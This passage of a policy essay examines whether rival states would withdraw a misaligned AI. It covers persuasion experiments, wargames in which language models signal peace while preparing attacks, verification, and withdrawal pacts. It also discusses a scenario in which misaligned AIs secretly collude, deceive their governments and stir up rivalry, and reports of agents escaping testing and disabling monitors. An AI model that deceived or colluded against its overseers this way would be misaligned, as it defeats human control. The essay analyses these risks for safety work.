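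Their explanation also suggests that peacemakers can help. With a peacemaker, players chose the hawkish action only 18.5% of the time, about half as often as without one. In theory, a peacemaker should have made no difference, because he recommends peace whatever he knows. The benefit may fade with practice. Among people who had first played without a third party, a peacemaker's hawkish and dovish messages no longer had significantly different effects, although peacemakers sent so few hawkish messages that this comparison is weak.

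The experiment shows that a neutral person can calm a conflict. It doesn't show that rivals would listen to an AI, particularly one that either of them had built. A misaligned AI might also have its own reasons to make peace. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, all three AIs urge governments to keep the arms-control treaty, which protects the AIs' secret deal.

### Whether an AI could persuade people

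Some of these schemes require an AI to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those after a non-political chat.

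The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

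| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. In another experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

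The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Officials who take advice from an AI might therefore get some protection by restricting how much it writes or giving its human critics more time to answer.

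The study is good evidence that AI can influence ordinary people, but officials deciding whether their government should keep or drop an AI are in a rather different position, because they have colleagues, intelligence reports and opponents who argue back. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The researchers also told the AI what to argue for, so it did not choose to persuade anyone. The arguments were about British policies, not a foreign rival's intentions.

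Lupia and Menning (2005), in *When Can Politicians Scare Citizens Into Supporting Bad Policies?*, model a politician who describes a threat, truthfully or not, to win support for a policy that is bad for voters. They conclude that politicians cannot manipulate people through fear as easily as popular accounts suggest. They also argue that findings about fear apply better to some issues and leaders than to others, and mention abstract or distant issues and secretive leaders in particular. A rival's future AI is an abstract threat that voters cannot inspect for themselves, so it is unclear how far the paper's conclusion applies to it.

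### AI systems in simulated crises

An AI might also worsen a rivalry by giving belligerent advice. Researchers have tested this by having language models play governments in imaginary crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

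The models often signalled peaceful intentions while preparing an attack, and reasoned about what their opponents would believe. They responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

The models' behaviour depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, whereas GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as seemingly passive until it faced defeat at a deadline, when it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. A government that had tested such a model only in calm conditions could badly misjudge the advice the model would give in a crisis.

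Earlier studies found similar tendencies in weaker models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which models managed a 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 actions. All of them escalated at first and tended toward arms races, and some turned suddenly to nuclear weapons. In another study it describes, Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so language models are not all equally belligerent. In Mazarr's *AI as Strategist* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reacted to one another's moves in various scenarios. Even models that recognized the danger of escalation could spiral toward conflict. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because he tried relatively few scenarios.

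These simulations show that models can deceive an opponent and that their advice might make a crisis worse. They are much weaker evidence that a model would deceive the government it works for. Payne's game let the models choose what to announce separately from what to do, which encouraged bluffing, though he considers the deception spontaneous. The models also played leaders who wanted to win, not third parties trying to set two countries against each other, and they had nothing to gain from staying in use.

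No model in any of these studies stirred up a rivalry on its own initiative, and OpenAI and Anthropic described no such behaviour in their reports on the incidents of July 2026. Researchers could test for it more directly by having a model advise one of two rival governments, showing it evidence that its government was considering replacing it, and checking whether its reports about the other side became more alarming.

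### Whether exposure would unite the camps

An AI that tried to turn two camps against each other would risk them finding out and joining forces against it. Germany took a similar risk in January 1917, when it secretly proposed an alliance to Mexico and encouraged it to reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. As Evdokimov and Garfagnini explain, Germany sent this message, the Zimmermann Telegram, to entangle the United States in a war with Mexico and so keep it out of the one in Europe. Britain intercepted the telegram, and the German foreign secretary publicly confirmed it was genuine. Mexico stayed out, and in April the United States declared war on Germany.

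Exposure worked in that case because both governments could believe the evidence and neither needed Germany. Exposure would work less well against an AI that one camp relied on. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, both leaders know from the start that the provocateur wants conflict, and his messages still work because they reveal something true about A. To stop him, the leaders would need to silence him or keep him from learning A's intentions, which for an AI adviser would mean taking away its access to the government's deliberations.

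The camps also have to agree on what their findings mean. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States publishes a redacted version of its test results, and Chinese experts dismiss them as an American attempt to discredit an AI that would not obey. By December, Elara-3 has told American leaders that Agent-4 and its Chinese partner are behind much of the conflict, but the governments that host Agent-4 keep using it.

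Competing AIs might expose one another, since each has reason to look for faults in the others and may be better at finding them than people are. In the scenario, Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4 responds by pointing out the most suspicious things Elara-3 has done, and the scientists cannot tell which AI to believe. The scenario's author still thinks an honest AI has an advantage, because false stories eventually conflict with the facts. He also expects that having more leading companies makes it more likely that at least one will build an aligned AI, though he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues.

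Two misaligned AIs may prefer to cooperate. China's AI discovers what Agent-4 is but keeps the secret, because each AI expects to end up powerless against the United States if it acts alone. Chinese officials then rely on the same AI to tell them whether Agent-4 is safe. They would probably have dismissed a warning from Elara-3 as American propaganda, unless both governments had already agreed on how to test each other's systems.

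## What one camp can do without its rival's consent

A camp can weaken the trap on its own by making its current AI easier to replace. A camp that can drop its AI without falling behind has little reason to tolerate a dangerous one, however much it fears its rival.

### A fallback model and a second developer

The simplest preparation is to keep an older, well-tested model ready to take over. It only has to be good enough to stop the rival from taking the lead. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. So an American company that went back to a three-month-old model would probably still be ahead of its Chinese competitors, and one that went back six months would be about level with them.

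The owner has to keep its software compatible with both models and rehearse the switch, so that people who rely on the newer model can manage with the older one. The plan fails if both models have the same fault, which is quite possible when one company has trained them by similar methods. The rival also gains ground each month that the camp depends on the older model, so falling back mainly gives the camp time to repair or replace the newer one.

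A second developer protects a camp against faults specific to one company. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic in February 2026 because OpenAI was available. But relying on two developers divides a camp's resources. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, while a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, more competitors also usually make everyone less careful. And a second developer helps little if its systems misbehave too, as both OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026.

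### Who decides, and on what evidence

A camp can replace its AI only if someone has the authority to install the replacement. In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model in the world, offline within three days of its release. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, attributes this to a private letter in which the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to the model. The department apparently acted after a phone call from Amazon's Andy Jassy and out of concern about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. A camp can therefore withdraw even its best model within days. But outsiders could not judge the evidence, and companies could try to use such an informal process against their competitors.

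A rule made in advance could name the official who decides, the model that takes over, and the findings that trigger the switch, such as an AI disabling its own monitoring. Officials would then weigh the danger from the rival only when they set the threshold, not after every incident. But the rule will sometimes remove a harmless model, and it fails if the people who made it rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic replaced its main safety commitment before any competitor had forced it to. A law is harder to change than a company policy, though legislators may fear the rival as much as executives do.

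Such a rule also needs evidence that the decision-makers believe. A government institute or an independent group with full access to a model can provide it without the rival's cooperation, because only the camp itself has to trust the testers. Their work can settle disputes about how dangerous the present AI is and whether the fallback is safer. However, testing takes time, and giving more people access to a model raises the risk that someone leaks its secrets. Tests may also be inconclusive, particularly if the AI recognizes them. Unless the rule covers that case, officials will probably decide out of fear of the rival.

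A country can adopt basic rules of this kind without losing its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists typical proposals: large developers would publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could attack infrastructure or help create biological weapons, and report dangerous results. The article describes these demands as a relatively small burden. Slowing development would be a larger one, and whether the United States could do that and keep its lead depends on how far behind China is and why.

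### How far behind China is

The research organization Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed models. For most of 2025, its estimate had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

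The two estimates overlap, but they measure different things. Epoch uses an index of general ability and averages the gap over time, so a recent change has little effect on the result. The British institute tested cybersecurity skills. According to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, the tests covered separate tasks, such as finding security flaws and analysing encryption, as well as larger attacks that the models carried out on their own. China could be seven months behind in general ability and four months behind at hacking. The hacking gap is more relevant to an official worried about attacks on the power grid, and the general gap to one worried about economic competition.

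Both figures are also backward-looking, since they match a current Chinese model with an older American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) defines the gap as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another. If progress gets harder, China might need nine months to reach today's American level even though its models match American ones from six months ago. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters most is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. China develops some of its capabilities at home but derives others from American models and chips, and a slowdown would affect the two differently.

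### What a slowdown would do to Chinese AI

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that if the United States slowed down, Chinese AI companies would slow down too. Many people assume instead that China would keep its pace and eventually take the lead. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies progress faster by "drafting", or following closely behind American ones, much as a cyclist saves energy by riding behind the leader. Followers can distill the leaders' models, copy proven methods, buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, or steal secrets.

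The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The first figure comes mainly from Epoch. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead, because Epoch dates models by their public release and American companies often hold back their best models for months.

The second figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. By its count, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch observes. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole gains them somewhat more time than that.

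The estimate for distillation is the weakest part of this calculation. It relies partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's best model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A small model's gain on one test is hard to convert into months of progress for the most advanced models. Still, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft independently reaches a similar conclusion, that China's lag could almost double without distillation.

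ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. In the first, the United States limits what goes into AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability requires several times more computing power. As a rough illustration, if 16 times the computing power (four doublings) is worth 13 months, and every doubling is worth the same, each doubling is worth a little over three months.

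| Computing power American laboratories keep | Advantage over Chinese laboratories | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |

These figures depend on past trends continuing. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a country that lets them do so freely might gain on a more restrictive one much faster than the table indicates.

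In the second scenario, American companies keep developing at full speed but spend longer testing each new model for safety before releasing it. Suppose drafting is worth six months to China and American companies delay their releases by six months. Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap may stay the same or widen. American companies would lose some revenue, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

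Release delays therefore seem to preserve more of the American lead, but they do less to prevent loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during internal testing, and a later release date would not have stopped them. Limits on development address that danger more directly but reduce the lead more.

### Doubts about the American margin

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies are unlikely to make better use of their chips than American laboratories, which can run more experiments and should therefore find at least as many efficiencies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that even a company that instantly understood a competitor's new methods would need perhaps three months to train a model with them, while the competitor moved further ahead. The paper argues that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

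Another complication is that American companies are already making distillation harder. Anthropic reports early signs that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects some distillers to get around them. If these measures last, China will fall further behind and the United States can slow down more safely. But delaying releases will then set Chinese companies back less, because they will already have lost much of what they gained from American models. Counting the same six months for both the measures and the delays would overstate their combined effect.

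The measures may also work least well for programming, where the lead matters most. American companies can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses it for programming still sees the code and the actions it takes. Chinese developers can run the code to check it and train on what works. In ChinaTalk's view, programming is where they have copied most and are closest to the Americans. An AI needs programming ability to attack computer systems or build its own successor, so an average lag of seven months may overstate the margin for safety.

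Over a longer period, cutting China off could make it a stronger competitor. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* describes how Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese media report paraphrases him as arguing that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took first place on a widely followed ranking of programming ability. Moonshot attributes the gains to changes in the model's architecture and denies that they came from distillation. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that China could close the gap quickly even if American companies pulled ahead again.

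Events in late 2026 provided a partial test. On 19 November, a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress that such access made up nearly a quarter of China's supply, and smuggled chips another fifth. The Chinese developer Z.ai was already behind schedule with its next major model, partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot reportedly expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all foreign computing power.

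These reports support the view that Chinese progress depends heavily on American technology. They are weaker evidence about a slowdown, because American companies were still developing new models at the time. Chinese companies also have stockpiles of chips and may find intermediaries in other countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

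Parrack thinks the United States could slow down even if it lost its lead of a few months in research, because its larger advantage is in computing power. American laboratories could use twice as much of it for research as China does and devote the rest to safety, security and everyday applications. If both countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many of them. He also argues that a steadier pace might not slow progress much, since accidents have already forced OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release. He says this could go wrong if China pools its computing power when American companies cannot, if export controls fail, or if the United States misjudges its lead. Running more models is also an advantage only if they are under control, because untrustworthy ones would endanger their owner.

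### Deterrence by sabotage

A camp might also stop its rival's project by force. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every state expects this, none has much reason to try. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating measures, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It cites precedents including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's.

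Mutual deterrence requires no trust between the rivals. Each state only has to see what the other is building and be able to damage it. A state that can do both may switch off its own dangerous AI without giving its rival the lead, so it loses less by replacing that AI. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*, mutual deterrence also slows down both sides, which a race would speed up.

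But the ability to sabotage can frighten a rival that had no plans to dominate anyone. A weapon that disables a research project might also disable the AI defending a country's networks. A government that expects such an attack has reason to hide its projects and keep a distrusted AI running for defence. An accident could also look like sabotage. If a government suffered an attack like the one on Hugging Face and didn't know whose model was responsible, it might blame a hostile state.

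Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. With AI, a government would have to decide which of many training runs crossed the line, and judge its rival's progress from poor information. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. A state could act too early and start a needless conflict, or wait so long that the AI may be able to defend itself.

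Better security could also make deterrence more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could stop them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be very unstable. Their warning conflicts with Parrack's advice to use a slowdown to protect American laboratories from spies. Such protection would preserve the American lead but would also make it harder for China to monitor American projects or stop them by milder means.

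Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They think states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats more stable. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat physical attacks as a last resort. If threats of sabotage are unavoidable, governments should prepare for them. But a threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it, so the rivals would still need some shared idea of which projects go too far.

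### The fear that remains

By preparing at home, a camp can lose less if it drops its AI, but this does little to reduce its fear of its rival. An American government with excellent fallback models would still expect to fare badly under Chinese domination, and its caution would not make China's AI less likely to escape. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the camp would still tolerate a 12% risk of losing control even with a much stronger safe AI.

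If the United States protects its lead by cutting off chips and distillation, its rival may even become more afraid, and so more attached to its own AI. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American laboratories have recast as theft and a security threat. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that would keep it permanently in second place.

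## Agreements between rival camps

Rival camps can reduce their fear of each other by acting together. In one such arrangement in Padró i Miquel's model of rulers, people on both sides stop their leaders from exploiting them.

### Two groups that police their own leaders

A vow to oust leaders over small thefts is not credible when one group makes it alone. In Padró i Miquel's Proposition 2, both groups make the vow, and each extends it to thefts from the other group:

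1. Every leader taxes both activities equally and gives both groups the same patronage, stopping where another unit would be worth less than it costs.
2. Each group ousts its own leader if he departs from these terms, even if only the other group suffers.
3. If a group ever fails to do so, the pact ends for good, and both groups go back to tolerating greedy leaders.

While the pact lasts, ordinary people lose nothing when power changes hands. B's leader would treat A's people as fairly as their own leader does, so the fear gap is zero and they can safely oust a leader who steals. If either group let its leader steal, greedy leaders would return on both sides, so each group has a reason to keep its word.

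A leader can still tempt his supporters by offering to rob only the other group and share the proceeds. In the first worked example, where people gave the next period a weight of 0.9, they paid 1.29 per period under their own leader and 2.29 under the rival's. Going back to those taxes would cost each of A's people about 14.8 over time, so their leader would have to offer each of them more than that. If they gave the next period a weight of only 0.5, each would lose 0.5 if the pact collapsed. With groups of equal size, a leader could then buy their support by taking 1 from each of B's people and passing on a little over half of it.

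This is why the result depends on how much people care about the future. Padró i Miquel proves that the pact can give both groups the best possible outcome if they care enough, and notes that similar pacts can still help somewhat if they care less. But each group has to trust the other to oust its own leader, and he calls trust "a rare commodity in a divided society". In his view, this explains why rulers work so hard to keep their citizens divided.

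### A pact to withdraw unsafe AI

Applied to AI, the pact would commit each camp to withdraw its own system when agreed evidence shows it is misaligned. If one camp refused, the other would no longer have to withdraw its own. Neither would need power over the other's computers, which makes the idea more practical than a joint authority that could switch off both systems.

The pact would not remove all of the fear, however, because a rule against misaligned AI leaves the rival free to keep an obedient one and use it for conquest. Among the ethnic groups, by contrast, the rule that stops leaders from stealing also makes the rival's leader harmless. If only one camp's AI fails the test, that camp has to withdraw while its rival carries on, and may then face the domination it feared. It would be much more likely to keep its word if the rival had also agreed to pause, or to limit what it did with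 its lead.

The camps also need a common standard of evidence. In the model, everybody can see the taxes, but even AI developers describe similar events differently. OpenAI called its agents' behaviour in July 2026 misaligned, while Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure. If a pact said only that camps must withdraw misaligned systems, a government could avoid its obligation by calling an incident an operational failure. A pact would be harder to evade if it listed observable acts, such as disabling a monitor or continuing an attack after recognizing that the target is real.

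Such a list would also catch some harmless systems. If each camp tests four safe models a year and the test wrongly condemns 5% of safe models, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 34%. If a false alarm meant abandoning a model forever, both camps would soon want to leave the pact, so the pact should probably allow a camp to repair a system and have it tested again. The pact could then reserve its harshest penalty for a camp that refuses to withdraw a system at all.

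Who runs the tests matters as much as what the tests measure. A camp that must withdraw any AI system it finds to be misaligned has a reason not to search thoroughly. If it must let the other camp's experts examine its systems, it may fear that they will learn its secrets. One compromise is for both camps to agree on the tests and have inspectors watch each camp run them on its own computers.

### When nobody can punish a breach

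In Padró i Miquel's model, the groups meet again in every period, so a group that breaks the pact suffers for it later. AI might give one camp a lead so large that its rival could no longer punish it. If that camp broke the pact, it would stay dominant and have no reason to regret it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a camp gains 1 by breaking the pact and then loses 0.5 in every later period because its rival stops cooperating too. If the camp values each period at 0.9 times the one before, the later losses add up to 4.5, so it keeps the pact. But if the breach might also produce a decisive lead that spares the camp those losses, the pact is worth breaking when the chance of such a lead is above about 78%. If the lead is itself worth another 5 to the camp, the threshold falls to about 37%. The rival can make the same calculation and may break the pact first.

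*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) reports that at a press conference on 20 November 2026, Trump suggested that the United States and China could set up safeguards together but repeated his claim that whoever wins AI wins. Someone who takes that claim literally should doubt that the threat of a later penalty would make the winner keep a promise.

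Two things reduce the danger of a camp breaking a withdrawal pact. First, the cheater would be relying on a system that has just failed a test for misalignment, and a decisive lead is of little use if the AI that produced it may escape. The danger is greatest when the cheater doubts the test. Second, the cheater needs time to gain an advantage. If a camp would need six months to turn a hidden system into a decisive lead, and inspectors would discover it within two, the rival would have at least four months to respond.

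The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, bases its detection goals on how quickly diverted material could be made into a weapon. It aims to detect a diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month if the material needs little further processing, and within a year for material that needs a lot. An AI pact would need similar estimates of how quickly a camp could gain a decisive lead by cheating, and those times would get shorter as AI sped up research. Such a pact would therefore be easier to start while neither camp is close to a decisive lead.

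### Checking what runs in a data centre

*Verification* means any method one camp can use to check that another is keeping an agreement. Most proposals concentrate on computing power, because the most advanced models need large numbers of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods of finding unauthorized training runs or data centres. Some need no cooperation from the suspected country, some need its permission, and others need rules about the chips.

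Satellite images are the easiest way to start checking compliance with an agreement. A large data centre has a conspicuous building, cooling equipment and a power supply that can match a small city's, and Epoch AI already ranks such sites by their power. But the images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model, running an old one or forecasting the weather.

Inspectors could find out more by examining records of the training. Shavit (2023) describes a system for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model. It has three parts:

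- Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights it is working on, in a form that identifies them without revealing them.
- The developer keeps a record of the training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors repeat parts of the run and check that the results match the snapshots.
- Governments track who owns the chips, so that nobody can build up a secret stock and train a model on it.

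The third part is getting harder. Records from the companies that make chips for American firms would not cover chips that China makes for itself. In November 2026, Bessent said China was buying few American H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A registry that both countries could trust would have to include Chinese factories.

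*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, designed to avoid relying on any single device. They include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and programmes for whistleblowers. If a government fooled one layer, another could still catch it. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

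| Method | What it can detect | Main weakness | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres and their approximate size | Cannot show what the chips are doing | In use |
| Chip registers and location checks | Chips missing from declared sites | Old stockpiles, smuggling and domestic production | Location software exists, but no shared register |
| Visits by inspectors | Undeclared chips, and whether machines are running | Needs the host's permission | Familiar from nuclear treaties, but not adapted to AI |
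| Training records and snapshots | Differences between a declared run and the real one | Useless for chips that nobody has declared | Research stage |
| Monitors on chips and networks | Forbidden kinds of computation | Tampering, and leaks of commercial or military secrets | Designs and early prototypes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and suppressed test results | Employees may fear punishment | Possible now, but harder in authoritarian states |

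Nuclear inspections also show that working technology is not enough, because each side must keep agreeing to be inspected. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic halted them in March 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Although both countries knew how to count warheads, inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

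A withdrawal pact is also hard to verify, because most of these methods detect large training runs, while withdrawal means that a camp stops using a model it already has. A model with a trillion weights can fit on a single storage drive, so no inspector can prove that every copy is gone. The camp could register a digital fingerprint of the withdrawn model, and inspectors could compare it with the fingerprints of models still running. But even a tiny change to the weights would alter the fingerprint, so inspectors would also need to compare how the models behave.

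It is therefore much easier to verify that a camp has stopped running a model on thousands of chips than that it has no copies left. The first check may be enough for a country that fears domination, since a rival would probably need to run many copies of an AI to manage its research or armed forces. It is less reassuring about the risk of an AI escaping, because one copy on a few forgotten servers could still cause trouble.

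### Making defeat less frightening

A camp that expects to live tolerably under its rival has less reason to cheat. In the tolerated-risk formula, promises to share the benefits of AI, or not to use it for domination, raise r, the value of living under a rival that keeps control. These promises help only to the extent that the other camp believes them. With the original numbers, if a promise would raise r from 0.25 to 0.75 and the camp is certain the rival will keep it, the tolerated risk falls from 41% to 21%. If the camp thinks the rival has a 40% chance of keeping it, the tolerated risk falls only to 33%.

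Sharing wealth mainly helps a camp that is afraid of losing out. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits large enough to equal a substantial share of the world economy. A company gives up little by making this promise early, while nobody knows who will win, and can write it into a contract that courts will enforce, whereas no court could make the winner pay in a contest between great powers.

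Governments have exchanged benefits for restraint before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in return they may develop peaceful nuclear technology with help from others. But shared technology can strengthen a rival. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Giving a rival access to advanced AI carries a similar risk, and it narrows the lead that lets the stronger camp be careful. Sharing medical discoveries or revenue is safer than sharing model weights or chips.

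A country that fears domination needs a reason to believe that the winner will leave it alone. Money does little to provide one, and written assurances have a poor record. In 1994, Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine had given up something it could not quickly recover, in exchange for a promise that Russia could break at any time.

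A more convincing guarantee leaves the weaker camp able to defend itself. That camp might keep enough computing power to run its own defences, or the ability to sabotage a bid for dominance. The two camps could also take small steps in turn, so that neither gives up much before seeing what the other does. These arrangements make domination harder as well as less likely, but they require the stronger camp to accept a limit on its power.

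American policy in late 2026 shows why a rival's assurances can be hard to accept. On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that the United States was pursuing "the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He said the aim was strategic stability, but insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. About two weeks earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. A Chinese official who fears exclusion from AI is likely to give more weight to those restrictions than to Colby's assurance.

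### Correcting exaggerated fears

When a rival is less dangerous than people think, accurate information can narrow the fear gap without any concession. Braley, Lenz and colleagues (2023) tested this on American voters in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*. They suspected that people tolerate attacks on democracy by their own party partly because they expect the other party to attack it first. The supporters in Padró i Miquel's model are in a similar position.

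In a survey of 1,973 people, Braley and colleagues found that partisans were more willing to break democratic norms if they thought their opponents would too. They then ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, in which people guessed how supporters of the other party felt about actions that undermine democracy. Some then learned how those supporters had answered. Most had underestimated their opponents' commitment to democracy. Those who saw the real answers became more committed to democratic norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

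A much larger study, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2024), compared the treatments on 32,059 Americans. Correcting people's beliefs about their opponents reduced support for undemocratic practices more than nearly all the other treatments did, but even the most effective treatment lowered it by only about 6 points on a 100-point scale. That could matter in a close election, though it would leave most people's views roughly unchanged.

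Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that the method also works on state legislators, who became less supportive of undemocratic practices after learning what the other party's voters thought. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) found that both parties greatly overestimated their opponents' support for political violence. Correcting this belief reduced participants' own support for violence by about a third in one experiment, and in another, some of the effect remained about a month later. Dias and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*.

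Every successful correction in these studies depended on the opponents being less hostile than people had assumed. If they had been as hostile as people assumed, the same procedure would have confirmed the fear, and if they had been more hostile, it would have increased it.

It is also much easier to find out what voters think than what a government will do with a decisive lead. Researchers can survey thousands of Democrats, but they cannot get candid answers from China's leadership or the American National Security Council, and either could change its mind after winning. Experts disagree about whether China is racing for superintelligence at all. If it is not, evidence of that could calm Americans considerably, but they would need a way to verify things a government cannot easily fake, such as how it uses its chips.

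### The talks between Washington and Beijing

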